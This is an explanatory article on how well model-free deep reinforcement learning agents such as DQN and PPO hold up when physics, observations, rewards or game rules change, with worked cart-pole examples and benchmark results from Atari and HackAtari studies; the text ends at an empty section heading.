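# Robustness of model-free deep reinforcement learning to changes in environment conditions

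## What a model-free agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent learns. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, counts video games, the magnetic control of fusion plasmas and the steering of stratospheric balloons among the field's successes, but notes that most such successes relied on very accurate simulators. Outside the simulator, a floor may be more slippery, a motor weaker or the light dimmer. An agent's nominal environment is the one it trained in, with its particular settings, and a shift is any difference between those conditions and the ones it meets later. Robustness is how well the agent maintains its performance under a stated set of shifts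 while its learned behaviour stays fixed. How robust an agent is depends on what the network learned in training, which a small mechanical task can illustrate.

### A pole on a cart

A cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard software version of the task, the agent receives four numbers at every step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It must then push the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. At the start of every episode, each of the four numbers is drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05.

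This description defines a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. It has a set of states S (here the four numbers), a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the next state from the current state and action, a reward function R, and a distribution ρ of starting states. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. The state must therefore include the velocities, because the angle alone does not determine whether a pole at 3 degrees is falling or recovering.

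The transition rule, also known as the dynamics, is ordinary mechanics in this case. For a small tilt θ and slow rotation, the pole's angular acceleration is approximately

(gθ − F/(M + m)) / (ℓ(4/3 − m/(M + m)))

where g is gravity, F the push (positive to the right), M the mass of the cart, m the mass of the pole and ℓ the distance from the hinge to the pole's centre. The benchmark library *CARL* (2021), which lets experimenters alter these constants, lists their defaults as 9.8 for gravity, 10 for the force, 1.0 and 0.1 for the two masses and 0.5 for the length, with 0.02 seconds between steps. If the pole leans 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) to the right and the agent pushes right, the formula gives roughly −13.8 radians per second squared, so the pole starts to swing back. None of the five constants is among the four numbers the agent receives.

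What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Without discounting, a full cart-pole episode has a return of 500, and one in which the pole falls after 50 steps has a return of 50. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 99.3 and 39.5, so the full episode still has the higher return, but the ratio between them falls from 10 to about 2.5.

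### Learning from experience

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. A value function gives the expected return under a given policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. A nearly upright pole in the middle of the track has a high value, while a pole at 11 degrees and still falling has a value close to 1, because hardly any steps remain.

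One family of algorithms learns Q and derives the policy from it. The best-known member is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced for video games. The network takes the state as input and outputs one estimate of Q per action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally acts at random to keep exploring. It stores every transition in a memory and trains on random batches from it, because consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data. Each update moves an estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Suppose the network predicts 55 for a push to the right, the pole stays up, and the highest estimate for the next state is 60. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 60, or 60.4, so the update raises the prediction.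 If the pole falls, the target is just the final reward of 1. A 2015 version added a second stabiliser, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A frozen copy of the network computes the targets and is updated to match the main network only periodically, so the targets do not move with every update.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, PPO, in which the network outputs action probabilities. The agent runs its current policy for a fixed number of steps, then computes an advantage for each action taken, which estimates how much better the outcome was than a learned value function had predicted. Gradient steps raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower that of the others. Since a large change based on one batch can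 wreck the policy, PPO clips the objective once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a push to the left had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, the objective offers no further gain for raising that probability beyond 0.6 in that round. After several passes over the batch, the agent collects fresh experience with the new policy.

### Where gravity goes

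Both algorithms are model-free. Mnih and colleagues call their method model-free because it learns directly from samples of the game without estimating how the game works. A model-based agent learns to predict the next state and reward, then uses the predictions to plan ahead or to generate practice experience. This brings it closer to what Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, call planning, the search for the best policy when the dynamics and rewards are already known.

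Unlike a model-free agent, a model-based agent has a model it can correct. If the poles become heavier, it can in principle revise its predictions and plan again with the same goal. In practice, having a learned model does not guarantee that an agent will adapt. *Before We Adapt* (2026) recounts that researchers found that Dreamer, a prominent model-based agent, also generalised weakly to unseen conditions.

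Gravity influences what a model-free agent learns only indirectly. Every target in DQN and every advantage in PPO comes from transitions that a gravity of 9.8 helped to produce, so the weights come to encode a rule such as "at this tilt and this speed of rotation, push right", with a switching point that suits 9.8. The rule depends on gravity, but the network has no input for gravity, and nothing in training under one constant value favors forming a separate quantity that could later be changed from 9.8 to 12. The data could not have isolated gravity's effect either. In the formula above, doubling both gravity and the push exactly cancels the effect of doubling the pole's length on the pole's angle, so an agent trained under only one combination of constants learns a response to the combination as a whole.

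Further learning could correct the response, but engineers normally freeze a policy's weights before they deploy it. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, deep reinforcement learning often needs too much experience, and is too unsafe during learning, to run in the real world. Second, in high-stakes uses someone will have to verify or audit the policy at considerable expense, and would probably have to do so again after each update. Researchers therefore test zero-shot generalisation, in which the agent faces new conditions and receives no gradient updates (*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, 2026).

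A policy with frozen weights can still adjust to changed conditions if it has a memory of recent steps. For example, it can respond differently when a pole swings back more slowly than it did in training. Biedenkapp describes methods that estimate the hidden conditions from such a history. However, a network trained in a single fixed environment cannot learn to make that estimate, because the conditions never vary during training.

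### A family of environments

An ordinary Markov decision process has no way to express "the same task with a heavier pole". Change the mass and the transition rule changes, which makes it a different process altogether. Hallak and colleagues supplied the missing notion with the contextual Markov decision process. They had websites in mind, where a visitor's behaviour depends on age, location or device, facts that stay fixed during the visit and that the site may be unable to see. Their definition has a set C of contexts, one shared set of states, one shared set of actions, and a function that assigns to each context c its own process

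M(c) = (S, A, T_c, R_c, ρ_c).

For the cart, c might be the mass of the pole, so that M(0.1) is the nominal environment and M(0.5) has a pole five times as heavy. The context can also be a list of values, as in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), where it consists of gravity, cart mass, pole length, pole mass and force for this task. Kirk and colleagues widen the definition to let the context also alter what the agent observes, and they require it to stay constant within an episode. Their context can be as uninformative as the random seed a game uses to generate a level.

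The formula for the pole shows that the same state and action can lead to a different next state when the context changes. With a lean of 0.05 radians and a push to the right, the pole accelerates back at about 13.8 radians per second squared at the default length, but at about 6.9 at twice the length. Making the pole five times heavier only lowers the acceleration to about 12.4, so the size of a change in a parameter is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

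An agent that observes the context c can in principle earn more reward than one that does not. Biedenkapp distinguishes context-oblivious policies, which receive only the state, from context-aware policies, which also receive the context. In his toy example, there is one state, and the action and the context can each be 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the action differs from the context and 0 otherwise. A context-aware policy can always earn 1, while a context-oblivious policy averages at most one half when the contexts are equally likely, however long it trains.

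Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) sketch a proof in *Contextualize Me* that, for any two contexts, either a single state-only policy is optimal in both, or the best action differs between them at some state reachable in both. At such a state, a policy that sees only the state must choose wrongly in one of the two contexts. They measure the resulting loss by the optimality gap, which is the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's return, averaged over contexts. The conflict disappears if the observations happen to reveal the context. They suspect that most reinforcement learning implicitly relies on this, though they do not consider it dependable.

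### Training return, test return and the gap between them

Write J(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c. Choose a set of contexts for training and another for testing. Then

training return = average of J(π, c) over the training contexts

test return = average of J(π, c) over the test contexts

generalisation gap = training return − test return.

*Dynamic Context Scheduling* (Mráz and Biedenkapp, 2026) uses a split of this kind on the cart-pole task, with pole length as the context and PPO as the algorithm. Each training episode starts with a length from a small pool. The smallest pool holds only the midpoint of a range, the next adds the two extremes, and larger ones fill in the spaces between. After training, the policy is run for 30 episodes at each of 16 fixed lengths, some within the training pool's range and others shorter or longer. The agent has to interpolate between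 practised lengths inside the range and extrapolate outside it. A policy may manage one and fail at the other, so a generalisation gap means little unless the test contexts are specified.

The gap can also be misleading on its own. A random policy will probably do equally badly everywhere, so its gap will be near zero, and a real weakness can go unnoticed if the test contexts happen to be easier than the training ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test return as the main measure, but they still consider the gap useful to report beside it. If one agent has a training return of 480 and a test return of 350, and another has 340 and 330, the first does better on the test. But its return fell by 130 when the conditions changed, while the second's fell by 10, so a cautious user might prefer the second agent for a new setting.

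For most of the field's history, nobody could have computed either figure, because the standard benchmarks had no separate test contexts. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers using Atari games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot-like bodies, evaluate the policy in exactly the environment where it trained. This would break a basic rule of supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and must be tested on separate data. The practice comes from classical reinforcement learning, which studied how an agent learns within one Markov decision process and used "generalisation" to mean coping with unfamiliar states of that process. Researchers wanted to know whether an algorithm could learn a task at all, and how fast. Schulman and colleagues, for example, scored each run on their simulated robot tasks by the average total reward over its last 100 episodes. That is a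 reasonable way to compare learning algorithms, and it requires no runs beyond training.

Testing a policy only in its training contexts cannot measure robustness, because the training and test averages are then the same quantity and the gap between them is zero for every policy, good or bad. Suppose two cart-pole policies both reach the maximum score of 500 at the default pole length, but one would also balance a pole twice as long while the other would drop it within a second. Tests at the default length cannot distinguish them. More episodes or training runs would only measure the same 500 more precisely. Random starting positions do not help either, since they vary the state in which an episode begins but not the length of the pole.

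## Kinds of change in an environment, and what robustness to them means

A cart-pole agent might meet a pole of a different length. The angle sensor could also read two degrees too high, the cart could start near the end of the track, or an engineer could compress the network to fit a cheaper chip. Researchers have called all of these changes "distributional shift", and have also used the term when nothing about the environment changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts the changes by the part of the agent's interaction with the environment in which they arise.

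### Five places for a change to enter

The taxonomy starts from a single step. The environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ and returns a reward r. The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution of these five quantities into five factors, each conditional on everything before it. Two assumptions then shorten the factors: the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the reward depends only on those two and the next state. The observation affects neither, except through the action it led to. The result is

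p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

On the cart-pole task, p(s) is the distribution of starting states, and it changes if episodes begin with the pole at 8 degrees instead of nearly upright. It is a separate factor only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from the previous step. The observation mechanism, p(o | s), changes if the angle sensor develops an offset. The policy implementation, p(a | s, o), changes if a network with the same weights runs on a chip with coarser rounding and sometimes outputs "left" where it used to output "right". A longer pole changes the transition dynamics, p(s′ | s, a). The reward mechanism, p(r | s, a, s′), changes if the operator starts deducting points for every step spent away from the centre.

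Under this definition, a shift is any difference between the earlier and later joint distributions for the same policy weights. It requires a change in at least one of the five mechanisms. The wider form of contextual decision processes already covered four of these, and this definition adds the fifth, policy implementation.

Two simultaneous changes can go undetected by someone who sees only part of the joint distribution, even though they cannot cancel out in the whole of it. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Later, the probability falls to 0.3 and the camera is mirrored, so it still shows "left" 70 per cent of the time. Observations alone don't reveal the changes until the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

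### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a worn motor adds a random error to every push on the cart. Wibowo and colleagues count this as changed dynamics. In their notation, a is the action before the noise, so the policy still picks "right" exactly as often as before, and only the effect of picking it changes. The error would also fit under policy implementation, since the cart no longer receives the push that the policy chose. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks with built-in disturbances, gives action noise its own category. Either convention works, but a claim of "robustness to changed dynamics" could mean that the tests used heavier limbs or only noisy motors.

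Changes in scenery are more awkward to classify. If a camera-guided robot arm is tested on a table with a new texture, the taxonomy counts this as a changed initial state, because the texture is present at reset and never changes. A lamp that moves during the episode changes the dynamics. Only a change to the camera itself, such as its position or field of view, changes the observation mechanism. All three reach the network as unfamiliar pixels, so an engineer concerned with that effect may find the division unhelpful, but it does show what someone would have to alter to reproduce the test.

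An agent's data can change without any shift in the environment. As a cart-pole agent improves, it spends time in states it never used to reach, so its data looks quite different from before, but none of the five mechanisms has changed. The environment has also not shifted when a policy trained on a fixed set of recordings enters situations the recordings hardly cover. The policy may well fail there, but the cause is the coverage of the data. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule also produce a different observation at every step without any shift. If they start moving two cells per step, the dynamics have changed.

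A change in another agent's behavior can count as a change in dynamics or in policy, depending on the analysis. From the viewpoint of a single agent, a rival is part of the environment, so the rival's new tactics change the dynamics. If the analysis treats all the agents jointly, the same event is a change in one of the policies.

### Fixed policies and policies that recover

Changes differ in when they happen as well as in which component they affect. Wibowo and colleagues call a change between training and deployment out-of-distribution, and a change that happens while the agent is still learning non-stationary. Some experiments combine the two. In one that they classify, a policy trained in simulation was tested on a real pendulum with an extra weight that the simulator had left out, first without further training and then after further training on the real device.

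Robustness concerns only the policy as it was when the environment changed, while adaptation is recovery through further learning or inference after the change. Generalisation overlaps with robustness but concerns conditions missing from training. For example, a policy that was trained on every pole length between 0.3 and 0.9 and can balance them all is robust over that range, but this is little evidence of how well it generalises to lengths outside it.

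A robust policy can respond to a change or ignore it. In the lava world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent learns to reach a goal past a lake of lava, and at test time the crossing has moved by one cell. A fixed policy could succeed with no new learning by looking where the lava is at each step and steering around it. It could also succeed without looking, by taking the route that stayed furthest from the lava in training. Fixed policies with a memory of recent steps are a borderline case between robustness and adaptation. Wibowo and colleagues count these policies' adjustment to new conditions as adaptation, even though the change falls between training and deployment.

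The difference matters most when conditions keep drifting. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of agents that keep learning after deployment, uses a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. While friction stays constant, frozen copies of the policy eventually do as well as the agent that keeps learning. Once friction rises, the frozen copies fall behind, because a policy trained on a smooth joint never learned the larger torques a rusty one needs.

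Adapting online can lower an agent's performance when conditions change little. *Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics* (2026) reports tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run, with ground friction at up to ten times its normal value. At normal friction, an agent trained with SAC, a common model-free algorithm, scored 6,540, while a version that adapted online scored 5,046. The plain agent was still slightly ahead at four times normal friction (5,358 against 5,261), but it was far behind at seven times (3,396 against 5,022) and still behind at ten times (3,054 against 3,777). The adaptive agent would therefore offer little benefit if friction were expected to rise no more than fourfold.

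The ability to adapt to one change also does not guarantee the ability to adapt to another. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), the model-free algorithm A2C ended with a normalised score close to 1 after the signs of the rewards were reversed, but only 0.326 after its observations were reversed.

### Average case and worst case

"Performs well over a set of shifts" can mean two different things. The average-case objective is to find the policy π that achieves

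max over π of E[ J(π, c) ], with the context c drawn from a distribution p(c),

where J(π, c) is again the expected return in context c. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up their tests this way. They draw lasting conditions such as body mass and gravity once per trial, and sensor or motor noise afresh at every step.

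The worst-case objective comes from the theory of robust Markov decision processes, which replaces the single transition rule with an uncertainty set U of possible rules. In the notation of Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, R(π, P) is the expected discounted return of π under transition rule P, and the aim is

max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P).

It is as if an opponent saw the policy first and then picked the least favourable dynamics in the set.

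To measure average performance, the designer has to specify how likely each condition is. Worst-case performance requires only a set of conditions, but the result depends on which conditions the set includes. Suppose policy A returns 500, 480 and 200 at three pole lengths, while policy B returns 380, 370 and 360. With equal weights, A has the higher average (393 against 370), but B has the better worst case (360 against 200). If the third length has a probability of 60 per cent and the others 20 per cent each, B also has the higher average, by 366 to 316. If the designer excludes the third length as unrealistic, A has both the higher average and the better worst case. Ordinary training uses one nominal environment, so the average and worst-case objectives are the same.

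*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that widening the distribution of training conditions makes the learning problem harder and may produce a more conservative policy. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) notes that practical worst-case methods give up some nominal performance in return for their guarantees. Kirk and colleagues argue more generally that improving generalisation without further assumptions is an ill-posed aim, because a gain in some settings may be a loss in others.

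*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) points out that worst-case problems are also NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, which means that no known method solves every large instance efficiently. The usual remedy is to assume rectangularity, which lets the opponent choose the transition probabilities separately for every state and action. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a step-by-step calculation much like the ordinary one then solves the problem efficiently.

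The assumption can change the problem considerably. In one of Grand-Clément's small examples, a good state is worth 1 and a bad state is worth 0. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p, and action 2 leads there with probability 1 − p. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, always choosing the same action guarantees a value of only 0. Choosing between the actions with a coin toss reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, and no policy can guarantee more, because p might be one half. Under full rectangularity, the opponent can set the two actions' probabilities independently and make both lead to the bad state, so the best guarantee falls to 0. For the cart, a rectangular set would similarly let the pole be long when it leans left and short when it leans right, which is impossible for a real pole. A policy prepared for such a pole is likely to be more cautious than necessary.

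Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings from episode to episode and trains the agent to perform well on average across them. Adversarial training approximates optimising for worst-case performance by training the agent against a learned opponent.

### One policy under different kinds of noise

Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah and added zero-mean random noise to different parts of the interaction. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate the returns.

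| Where the noise was | Standard deviation | Return | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | none | 5,751 | baseline |
| Observations, at test time only | 0.10 | 901 | −84% |
| Observations, at test time only | 0.15 | 616 | −89% |
| Actions, at test time only | 0.10 | 3,790 | −34% |
| Actions, at test time only | 0.15 | 3,072 | −47% |
| Rewards, in training only | 0.10 | 6,812 | +18% |
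| Rewards, in training only | 0.15 | 6,351 | +10% |

The policy kept about two thirds of its return under action noise of 0.10 and less than a sixth under observation noise of 0.10. This doesn't show that observation shifts are worse in general, because 0.10 is a different amount of disturbance in each place. It is an error of nearly 6 degrees in a joint angle, but only a twentieth of the range of a motor command, which runs from −1 to 1 on this robot. Action noise can also do more harm than observation noise. Zhao and colleagues tested PPO on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and found that noise of 0.2 cut the return by about 32 per cent when added to observations and about 43 per cent when added to actions.

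The reward rows do not belong in the same comparison, because their noise was present during training and absent from the test. Their figures compare three differently trained policies under identical test conditions. The gains might mean that noisy rewards help learning on this task, or they might reflect chance differences between training runs. The figures do not measure robustness to a changed reward. A frozen policy that receives no reward signal at run time cannot react to such a change, so it behaves as before and only its score differs.

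### Five shifts in one small world

Wibowo and colleagues found no earlier study that changed each of the five components in turn, in a single environment, while the agent kept learning, so they ran their own. Their environment is a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The agent sees only the cells around it and can move in four directions or stay put. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C (a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO) for 400 episodes and changed one component after episode 250. They repeated every condition five times and measured the success rate.

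To summarise each response they devised a shift adaptation score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the average success rate over the 50 episodes before the shift (Z_pre), the average over the 150 episodes after it (Z_post), the lowest and final values in that later period (Z_min and Z_end), and the recovery time T. This last is the number of episodes from the shift until success climbs back to 0.90 after its low point. It is 150 if that never happens and 0 if no recovery was necessary. An intermediate figure adjusts the later average towards the earlier one,

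Z_final = Z_post + (Z_pre − Z_post) · (1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post),

and the score is

SAS = √(Z_final · Z_end) / (1 + (T/150) · (1 − (Z_end − Z_min)) · (1 − Z_end)).

The numerator rewards high success after the shift and at the end, and the denominator penalises slow recovery, particularly when the final level is still low. These are the mean scores:

| Component | What changed after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
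|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation mechanism | View is displaced by one cell along both axes | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | Network outputs are rounded to fixed steps | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward mechanism | Cost of a move rises from 0.0001 to 0.1; obstacle penalty and target reward shrink from 10 to 1 | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

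DQN handled moving obstacles better than any other shift, but A2C and PPO handled them worse than any other. DQN ended that condition with a success rate of 0.912, compared with 0.404 for PPO. With the displaced view, PPO did better than DQN. Its average success rate rose slightly, from 0.733 to 0.756, while DQN's fell from 0.958 to 0.440. However, PPO was still improving when the shift occurred, so ordinary learning may have hidden part of the damage. Scores varied widely between the five runs, and several of the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

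The score can also rank a run that lost more performance above one that lost less. Suppose that, after the shift, two runs average 0.60, fall as low as 0.40, finish at 0.80 and never reach 0.90. If one averaged 0.90 before the shift and the other averaged 0.60, the first scores about 0.66 and the second about 0.62. The standard for recovery also differed between algorithms, since PPO had to climb well above its earlier level of 0.733 to count as recovered, whereas DQN only had to come close to its earlier level.

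The separate measure of immediate impact needs even more care. It compares the success rate just before the shift with the rate one episode later, but each rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 0.02. DQN's reported drop of only 0.020 under the new starting positions is therefore the largest possible, and it means that DQN failed its first episode after the shift in all five runs.

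Despite these reservations, which algorithm looks robust depends on the test. DQN would look better in a test with only moving obstacles, and PPO in one with only a displaced view. The visual benchmarks that Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed had no overall winner either. A robustness claim therefore covers only the shifts that were tested, and to be usable it has to name the component that changed, the size of the change and whether the agent kept learning. Few claims cover many kinds of shift. The same paper classifies eleven earlier studies, chosen as illustrations, and none of them tested a changed observation mechanism or a changed policy implementation, so they provide no evidence of how their methods would perform with a knocked camera or a compressed network.

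## How much performance agents lose when conditions change

Measured losses range from almost nothing to nearly the whole score, depending on the task, the algorithm and the change. Two studies from 2018 found this spread. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) used three versions of each of six simulated control tasks, including the cart-pole. One version kept the physical constants at their defaults. A moderate version drew them afresh for every episode from a range around the defaults, and an extreme version drew them from outside that range. For the cart-pole, the moderate range was 5 to 15 for the push, 0.25 to 0.75 for the pole length and 0.05 to 0.5 for the pole mass. The study measured how often the agent reached a fixed goal in an episode, such as balancing the pole for 195 steps.

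PPO succeeded in 78 per cent of episodes when trained and tested on the defaults, and in 71 per cent when trained and tested on the moderate range. When test conditions differed from training conditions, its success rate averaged 48 per cent. Results varied widely by algorithm and task. A2C still balanced the cart-pole in 94 per cent of episodes under unfamiliar conditions, while PPO's success on Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell from 86 per cent to 10. The losses partly reflect the experiment's design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the defaults would struggle in the moderate version and fail in the extreme one.

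Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default mode of four Atari games for 50 million frames, then tested it without further training in alternative modes built into the games to entertain human players. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored 15.8 in a mode where vehicles vary their speed, while a DQN trained in that mode for equally long scored 29.9. In a mode of Space Invaders where the shields slide from side to side, the corresponding scores were 259 and 754. The comparison with an agent trained in the new mode is necessary because some modes are harder, with more and faster traffic, and almost any player would score less in them. Testing agents on an easier version of the game is another way to deal with this problem.

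### Editing a game's memory

HackAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for altering Atari games, usually to simplify them. The games' source code is not openly available, so the tool overwrites the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, for example, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars and cells 33 to 43 control their movement. Setting the colour cells to zero turns every car black, and setting the movement cells to the same number makes the cars drive in line. Finding the right cell takes some care. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect.

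Some alterations need extra logic. In the Lazy Enemy version of Pong, the program compares the ball's position in consecutive steps to find its direction. While the ball travels towards the agent, the program holds the opponent's paddle where it hit the ball, then lets the paddle move again once the agent returns the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO for 10 million frames on each original game and tested the frozen policies on altered versions. They also trained new PPO agents on the altered versions, and had at least three people practise on the originals and then play both. Some of the average scores were:

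| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still after hitting the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway: all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
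| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

PPO's score fell in all nine altered versions, slightly in Frostbite (313 to 265) and to zero in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. People's average rose in all but Boxing, where the loss of an arm makes the game harder. With so few players and such variable scores, small human gains like the one in Pong mean little. A stable score can also still be poor, as in the altered Pong, where people only matched a PPO agent that had lost most of its ability.

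### Agents and people compared

Much of the same team repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). By then HackAtari had more than 224 variations on more than 33 games. Most were simplifications, which should let people at least maintain their scores. The agents trained for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Some agents, including PPO and IMPALA (an algorithm designed to learn from many copies of a game at once), received only the pixels on the screen, while object-centred agents received the objects in the scene and their properties, such as position.

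IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games, while people improved on 13. The object-centred agents handled changed colours well but mostly failed when the game's logic changed, so unfamiliar pixels can't fully explain the losses.

The paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places. It seems that 160 people took part and 128 remained after exclusions, which leaves 134 unexplained. The paper also gives the number of variations tested as both 30 and 32, and its detailed list contains 32. These discrepancies are too small to alter the contrast between people and agents.

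A more serious problem is that participants always played the altered version last, after practising, so some of their improvement may have come from practice rather than the easier game. The 13 improvements therefore probably overstate how much the changes helped people. Even so, practice would have had to offset very large drops for people to have reacted as badly to the changes as the agents did.

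### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. The computer-controlled opponent keeps its paddle roughly level with the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle. As long as the two move together, both methods lead to the same actions and earn the same reward, so training does not favour watching the ball, the method a person would consider correct.

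Suppose the opponent hits the ball near the top of the screen and the ball heads for the bottom. In the ordinary game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball down, so an agent that copies the paddle's height meets the ball. In the altered game, the paddle stays at the top, so the same agent waits at the top and misses. The ball takes the same path in both games, so the agent's task is no harder in the altered one, and the opponent may even be badly placed for the next shot.

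PPO's fall from 16.0 to −12.6 fits this account. PPO scored 18.1 after training on the altered version, so that version is winnable and the algorithm can learn it. Delfosse and colleagues also describe earlier work in which agents could no longer catch the ball once the opponent was hidden. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect the network's output, had not revealed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles, as they might for an agent that played properly. Only changing the game showed how the agent used them.

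Far more training did not remove the dependence on the paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports that after 200 million frames, PPO scored 18 on the original Pong and −15 on the altered one, while IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6. Choosing between the two by training score would therefore have favored PPO, which did much worse in the altered game. IMPALA's result also shows that an agent can learn to play Pong from pixels without depending strongly on the paddle.

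### Why a loss on an easier task says more

A policy's return can fall because the best achievable return is lower under the new conditions, or because the policy now does worse relative to that best. With the optimality gap defined as before (the best achievable return minus the policy's own), the two parts add up exactly:

fall in return = fall in best achievable return + growth in optimality gap.

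If a change makes the task harder, the best achievable return falls, and that alone might explain the lower score. In Boxing with one arm, for example, even a perfect player would probably score lower. If the task is no harder, the best achievable return doesn't fall, so the optimality gap must have grown by at least as much as the score dropped. In Pong, PPO reached similar scores when it trained on either version, so practically all of the 28.6-point drop comes from a wider gap. The policy cannot have been following the ball as intended, because that strategy would have worked just as well in the altered game.

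This reasoning depends on what "easier" means. Kangaroo without its monkeys and falling coconuts is much easier for people, who can simply climb to the end of the level. PPO agents trained on the original game scored zero on this version, but so did PPO agents trained on it from the start. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the original agents had not learned to reach the end of the level because they never received the reward for it in training. The original game also gives points for punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys takes away a reward that is easier to find. The original agents had clearly not learned the intended goal, but their score of zero is poor evidence that they relied on a misleading visual cue like the paddle in Pong.

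*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* interprets the losses as signs of misaligned behaviour, in which agents have learned something other than what the designers intended. A lower score alone cannot establish this, because an agent might be competently pursuing the wrong goal (goal misgeneralisation) or might be unable to pursue any goal well in an unfamiliar situation. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, found the loss of competence more common in the cooking game Overcooked when they left extra onions and dishes on the counters or put onions in the pots before the agents started. In Pong, freezing or hiding one particular object causes the failure, which is direct evidence that the agents rely on a shortcut.

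The number of games on which an agent failed is also a rough measure, since the alterations differ in size and kind. A new maze changes most of what a player has to do, while repainting the cars in Freeway doesn't change how to cross the road. The games are also very simple compared with a street or a factory, so the percentages should not be applied to robots.

### Smaller losses in 2026

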